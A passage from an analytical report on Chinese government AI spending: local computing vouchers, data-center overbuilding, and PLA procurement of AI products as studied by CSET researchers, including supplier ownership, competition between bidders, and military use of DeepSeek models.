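The 2021 report then pairs its lower bound of $1.6 billion with an upper bound of $2.7 billion, the top of the military range in Acharya and Arnold's paper. Acharya and Arnold gave that figure "very low certainty", and it was one of the component figures they had asked readers not to cite alone. The two bounds don't form a single range, because the $1.6 billion is for equipment and the $2.7 billion is for research in 2018. Fedasiuk and colleagues nevertheless used them to conclude that the PLA's AI spending was likely on par with that of the U.S. military, and the contract data give little support for that conclusion.

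### Local subsidies since 2024

Many of the newer AI subsidies come from cities and provinces, often as vouchers that help companies rent computing power. An early Financial Times count, cited in PYMNTS's *China Offers 'Computing Vouchers' to Small AI Startups*, found at least 17 cities that had promised them. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from the think tank FPRI, describes the vouchers as part of a race among provinces, in which Zhejiang has offered to cover up to 8 million RMB. A typical voucher is worth less, at $140,000 to $200,000.

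Shanghai's 2025 subsidy program was one of the largest. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) lists 600 million RMB in vouchers that cover up to 30 percent of the cost of renting computing power, 300 million RMB for companies that use other firms' language models, and 100 million RMB for training data. A year later the city added grants for manufacturers, including up to 40 million RMB for renting computing power, according to *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026).

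Shenzhen pays up to half of a contract for training large models, or 60 percent for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million RMB, according to Global Times' *China's tech hub Shenzhen releases ‘vouchers’ to support AI research and development*. The city set aside up to 500 million RMB a year for developing and training models, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024). These limits are a poor guide to actual spending. The economist Sheng Songcheng estimates that Shenzhen spends 129 million RMB a year on vouchers and construction subsidies, though he may be counting different programs.

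With vouchers, local officials set the budget and the terms, but the company chooses what to rent and pays the rest, so less depends on official judgment than in a contest. It isn't wasteful in itself for many cities to offer the same voucher, since companies use the computing power for different work. The data centers are a greater worry. Sheng's (2026) column on local AI investment, *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”*, says that China had nearly 150 AI computing centers in operation by November 2024 and almost 400 more planned or under construction. Sheng complains that different regions build the same facilities, sometimes before looking for customers, and that systems for sharing capacity between regions are still inadequate.

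Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gives a more favorable, official account. It describes a “locally tailored but nationally coordinated” industry and reports that 71.4 percent of computing capacity was in use in June 2026. Sheng cites an estimate of 30 percent for AI computing centers. The figures probably differ largely because they measure different things. According to the party journal *Study Times*, the 71.4 percent is the share of server racks that are occupied, and an occupied rack may hold idle processors. In one eastern center that Sheng describes, less than half the racks were full and the installed servers ran at under 40 percent, so less than a fifth of the center's capacity was in use.

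### Central warnings

In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained that local officials always proposed the same new projects: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that six weeks later the NDRC said it wanted provinces to develop AI in complementary ways and would prevent disorderly competition. In August 2026 the NDRC again warned against copycat investment, in robots.

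The central government has also encouraged the construction it has criticized. In December 2024, Sheng notes, it made it easier for local governments to invest borrowed money in computing projects. Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI* reports that the NDRC promised at the August 2025 briefing to keep issuing computing vouchers. That same week, the State Council sent every province its *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), which set national targets for the use of AI. The instructions don't strictly conflict, since a province can adopt AI widely without building its own data centers, but local officials who want to build could easily use these policies as a justification.

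Many local governments kept building. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 authorities in Dongguan announced a 100 billion RMB data and computing park in the small town of Shatian. That is more than the whole national AI fund, but the plan runs to 2030 and may never raise the money.

### State and company investment

Company investment in AI is now far larger than any of these subsidy programs. The consultancy Rhodium Group projected that 13 Chinese companies would invest 932 billion RMB ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion*. Shanghai's 1 billion RMB in vouchers is about 0.1 percent of that. In 2018, the $6 billion that venture investors put into Chinese AI companies fell within CSET's range for public spending on AI research. These figures cover different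 kinds of spending, but they suggest that companies now supply a much larger share of the money.

There is no total for state spending on AI in 2026. CSET has translated the State Council's 2025 initiative and local policies such as the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), but it does not appear to have counted vouchers or local AI grants.

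Even a full count of grants would miss much of the state's role. Rhodium's 13 companies include telecom operators, the largest of which are state-owned, and Chinese technology companies rely more on bank loans than their American rivals. According to Sheng, local governments and their financing companies make up about 35 percent of investors in computing centers. The NDRC's projection of about 4 trillion RMB in new computing investment between 2026 and 2030 does not separate state from private money.

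## Military purchases of AI

Unlike guidance funds and subsidies, military purchases give the state a product for its money, and public notices make them easier to trace.

### From request to award

A buyer may begin by announcing what it needs or plans to buy. It then asks companies for price quotations or opens a tender, companies submit bids, and the buyer publishes a notice naming the winner, often with the price. A buyer can also choose a supplier without competition, as happened in about 18 percent of the 2020 equipment awards that Fedasiuk and colleagues collected.

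The public record usually ends with the contract award notice. The supplier presumably delivered in most cases, but the notice doesn't show whether the product worked or whether any unit used it.

Many of the buyers are companies and institutes rather than military units. Of the 18,354 public equipment awards in the 2020 sample, only 3,726 came from the PLA's five service branches: the Ground Force, Navy, Air Force, Rocket Force and Strategic Support Force (which then handled space, cyber and information warfare). The other 14,628 came from state-owned arms companies, regional theater commands, and institutes and academies under the Central Military Commission, the body that runs the armed forces.

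To find the AI contracts, Fedasiuk and colleagues searched for 14 keywords, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and got 523 results. Some were irrelevant. For example, the Chinese word for "learning" also matched contracts for military education. The researchers removed 180 contracts by hand, which left 343. They dropped automatic drilling equipment but kept off-the-shelf drones and "intelligent" power distribution. One of the Ground Force's larger contracts, at $275,000, was for an "intelligent packaging system" for bullets. The sample therefore contains many products that sellers describe as intelligent but that may use little or no modern AI.

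The service branches made 188 of the 343 AI awards, a much larger share than they made of equipment awards in general. But the largest single buyer was the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state-owned maker of missiles, satellites and drones. CASC and its subsidiaries made 82 of the awards. Some of what they bought probably went into equipment for the PLA, but these purchases are poor evidence of what military units wanted.

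### What they bought in 2020

Of the 343 contracts, 121 were for vehicles, mostly drones, and 63 were for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. Another 38 were for maintenance and logistics, 29 for information and electronic warfare, 22 for simulation and training, 15 for command and control, and 14 for automatic target recognition.

These categories are rough. When the researchers checked their labels against an AI assistant's, only half matched at first, and 62 percent matched after the researchers revised some labels. They often could not tell whether a drone flew itself or had a remote pilot. Secrecy also distorts the mix of public contracts. Few of them concern command, although Chinese strategists expect AI to transform it. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most important command projects are probably classified.

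| Service branch | Public equipment awards | AI awards | AI share | Main AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Support Force | 1,674 | 65 | 3.9% | Intelligence, information warfare, vehicles |
| Ground Force | 682 | 58 | 8.5% | Vehicles, maintenance, electronic warfare |
| Navy | 1,102 | 51 | 4.6% | Vehicles, intelligence and surveillance |
| Air Force | 199 | 10 | 5.0% | Vehicles, maintenance, electronic warfare |
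| Rocket Force | 69 | 4 | 5.8% | Four unrelated projects |

The Air Force published few contracts of any kind, and AI made up as large a share of them as it did for the five branches together. These shares don't support the conclusion Fedasiuk and colleagues draw from the ten Air Force AI contracts, that this branch appears much less interested in AI than the Ground Force or Navy.

The branches bought somewhat different things. The Strategic Support Force bought tools for monitoring public opinion and detecting cyber threats, while the Navy bought seabed mapping. These differences follow from the branches' existing missions and did not require anyone to coordinate AI purchases.

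Some of the Navy's purchases appear to overlap. In June and July 2020, its Submarine Academy bought bulk ship-tracking data from Elane, drawn from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their positions. Other naval units signed similar contracts with two other suppliers. This is probably the clearest case of duplication in the 2020 sample, since one subscription might have served the whole Navy. However, Fedasiuk and colleagues did not compare the data, and the units may have needed data for different waters or periods.

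Evidence of coordination among the arms companies is weaker. They appear in the records as both buyers and suppliers of AI equipment, and Fedasiuk and colleagues suggest that they may be specializing in different areas. But companies can also buy from each other without having agreed on who makes what. Several PLA units and arms companies buy ready-made drones through a public website called the Drone Network, but each places its own orders.

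### State and private suppliers

Contracts in 2020 were much less concentrated among suppliers than among buyers. Of the 343 contracts, 331 named a supplier, and these went to 273 different suppliers. Most won a single contract, and none won more than four. Private companies made up 166 of the 273 suppliers (61 percent), and 108 of those companies, or 40 percent of all suppliers, were founded in 2010 or later. CSET's summary of the study therefore overstates the result when it describes most of the suppliers as private technology companies founded after 2010. Most of the private companies had fewer than 50 employees.

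For 2023 and 2024, McFaul and colleagues had a much larger sample of 2,857 awards. They identified AI contracts with keywords and a language model, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed. Their definition is also broad, since it includes data collection and hardware that might run AI, and their keywords for contract titles include "server" and "data". The PLA itself was usually the buyer, unlike in the 2020 sample.

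CSET's researchers counted 3,789 bidders and 1,560 winners. Roughly 2,000 bidders never won anything, but the two counts aren't quite comparable because the second merges subsidiaries with their parent companies and the first apparently does not. The researchers then looked closely at the 338 organizations that had won at least twice, sorting them into state-owned enterprises (SOEs), research institutions, and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report any state ownership.

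| Repeat winners, 2023–2024 | Organizations | Contracts | Value where priced | Average priced contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| SOEs | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

(McFaul and colleagues do not give the number of SOE contracts in their text. The figure of 410 follows from the average price and the 21 percent of SOE contracts that had no price.)

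Private firms lead in number of companies and contracts, but state-owned enterprises (SOEs) receive more of the money. Nontraditional vendors made up 72 percent of the repeat winners and won nearly half of their contracts, while SOEs took about 63 percent of the money. A typical vendor won three contracts, while the SOEs averaged about ten each, at more than four times the price. The largest SOE, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), won 90 contracts. Only one nontraditional vendor won as many as 20.

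More than half of the money paid to state-owned enterprises, $132.9 million, went to research institutes and laboratories that belong to the arms companies. The PLA was thus making many small purchases from new companies while still giving most of its larger public AI contracts to established suppliers.

If every unpriced contract was worth the average for its group, the SOE share falls only to 61 percent. The missing prices matter less than the organizations that won only one contract, which took another $148.4 million and which McFaul and colleagues did not classify. Nontraditional vendors would have had to win about 96 percent of that money to overtake SOEs in the whole sample. SOEs therefore very likely led by value overall, though probably by less than among the repeat winners.

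The distinction between the groups is imprecise because McFaul and colleagues relied on what organizations report about their own ownership. The top nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021. Its new owners included iFlytek executives, and iFlytek has links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden, also classed as nontraditional, was founded by a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, holds the "Little Giant" title, and has received investment from two provincial-level governments. Companies like these are outside the old defense groups but not independent of the state. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden state ties.

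### How much competition there was

McFaul and colleagues found that nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 percent of their bids, while SOEs won 63 percent. They think these similar rates challenge the view that SOEs face little competition in military procurement, at least for contracts like these. They warn that the bid data are incomplete because each notice lists at most the three most competitive bids.

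A more serious problem is that the sample includes only companies that won at least twice. If one small company wins three of five bids and another loses all five, only the first is counted, and the measured success rate is 60 percent instead of 30. This probably inflates the rate for small private companies more than for SOEs. CETC has hundreds of subsidiaries, and their losing bids count in its rate as long as the group has won twice, while a small company that keeps losing is left out. The sample also includes contracts awarded without competition, where the only bidder always wins. The similar rates are therefore weak evidence that private companies compete on equal terms.

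The number of bidders is better evidence of some competition. Companies have good reasons to bid even for small contracts. A public win can lead to invitation-only PLA contracts, often at higher margins, and registered military suppliers can get government subsidies. But McFaul and colleagues note that the PLA still shields SOEs from competition for major weapons systems. Tengden's TB-001, a combat drone used by the Rocket Force, is one of the first complete weapons systems that a non-state company is known to have sold to the PLA.

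The military's published AI purchases grew during the period. The notices have a gap in early 2023, so the fair comparison is May through December of each year. Awards rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. McFaul and colleagues report 16 percent, perhaps because they divided by the later figure. The awards' total value rose 12.5 percent, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Two years is a short time, and some of the growth could come from units publishing more of their purchases or from sellers putting "intelligent" in more product names.

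### Military-civil fusion

Many civilian companies and universities are now winning military contracts, which is the aim of China's military-civil fusion policy. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, won 15 in 2023 and 2024. Fedasiuk and colleagues were confident in 2021 that the policy was improving the PLA's access to private AI, but McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether the policy is responsible for the wider range of suppliers.

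It seems right to be cautious about crediting military-civil fusion with bringing in nontraditional vendors. Of the 243 such vendors, 73 date from 2015 to 2017, when Chinese leaders were promoting fusion, but civilian technology companies were growing quickly anyway and guidance funds were multiplying. A military that wanted good software would probably have turned to some of these companies without a special policy. However, private companies used to face steep and sometimes insurmountable barriers to military contracts, and since 2013 Beijing has introduced reforms to let them in. These reforms probably had some effect.

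Measuring the reforms' effect requires the private share of awards before and after them, counted the same way. CSET's two supplier studies can't provide this because both cover years after the reforms began. Their methods also differ. The 2020 study used business records to identify companies with majority state ownership and counted all suppliers, while the later one relied on self-reported ownership and classified only repeat winners. These differences may account for the entire rise from 61 percent private to 72 percent nontraditional.

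Two findings suggest that official programs reach only some of the suppliers. Fedasiuk and colleagues list China's AI industry alliance, which ran the contest that iDeepWise won, among the tools of military-civil fusion, but only 24 of the 273 suppliers in their study were members. Only five of the repeat winners in 2023 and 2024 had headquarters in Zhejiang, a province with a strong AI industry and generous computing vouchers. Beijing had 97, and Sichuan and Shaanxi, two older defense centers, had 50 between them. A strong local AI industry evidently doesn't lead to many military contracts by itself. Existing ties to the arms industry may matter more, although Guangdong, which is not a traditional defense center, had 20.

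### Similar requests and quick trials

Probasco and colleagues reviewed a large part of the more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, concentrating on command, intelligence, communications and cyber operations. These requests are the best place to look for duplicated work among PLA units, but they rarely identify the unit behind them, so readers usually can't tell whether similar requests came from many units or from one office.

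The most obvious overlap is in base security. The PLA published several requests for systems that use cameras, license plate readers and fingerprint scanners to monitor people and vehicles at military installations. Probasco and colleagues describe the requirements as “strikingly similar to one another”. The overlap isn't necessarily wasteful, since every base needs its own cameras, and it could even reflect coordination if the bases were copying a common template. But by buying separately, the PLA may still have missed a bulk discount and ended up with systems that don't work together.

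Software is a better test of duplication, because one program can serve many users. Probasco and colleagues saw many requests for tools to work out normal shipping patterns from AIS signals, the same kind of data that several naval units had bought separately in 2020. They also saw repeated requests for weather prediction at sea. Some of these requests may be duplicates, or the units may have had different needs, such as a forecast for submarines and another for landing craft. The published descriptions are too short to tell.

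Probasco and colleagues give no example of several units buying a system together, though they were not looking for one. A few requests were for systems that would connect different users, such as a "collaborative tactical cloud" and visitor terminals that exchange information with the police ministry's network. The PLA also asked for ways to manage and move data across different networks, which suggests its existing systems don't connect easily.

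The requests had small budgets, and most had short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think many were for prototypes and that the PLA may not expect every project to succeed. One of those colleagues, CSET researcher Sam Bresnick, argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (2026), an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that the small sums and short timelines suggest the PLA wants to find out quickly and cheaply which technologies work. If so, some overlap between projects may be useful, but the requests don't show whether anyone compares the results and shares them. The short deadlines probably also discourage joint projects, since several units would first have to agree on what they need.

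The PLA seems less open to new suppliers than to established ones. Many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years. Probasco and colleagues argue that the rule is not universal, citing requests for models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. These requests do not necessarily show an exception, because DeepSeek's models are openly available and an older company could win the contract and install one.

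DeepSeek's models have become a common starting point for military projects. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, reported in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months had called for tools based on DeepSeek models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis by McFaul and Bresnick, gives more examples. One unit wanted DeepSeek for translation and flight path analysis. Another, in Anhui province, wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and other large models. Other requests concerned propaganda and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles.

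These projects have different purposes, so they are not simply duplicates. Units can also choose the same model without central instruction because it is good and free to download. Using one model may make tools easier to share later. But if each unit pays its own contractor to install the model and connect it to military data, the PLA could be paying for much of the same work many times.

Requests for American chips suggest that military units have some freedom to depart from Beijing's preference for domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick report that many procurement documents require domestic technology, in line with the national push for self-sufficiency, but they also found hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to U.S. export controls, for modeling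 work that used DeepSeek and Alibaba models. In July 2024, a unit asked to rent supercomputer time and required the supplier to be able to offer Nvidia chips. These buyers may have had permission to make an exception. McFaul and Bresnick, who wrote for an American debate about export controls, do not say how many requests insisted on Chinese technology, so it is hard to know how often units ignored the preference for it.
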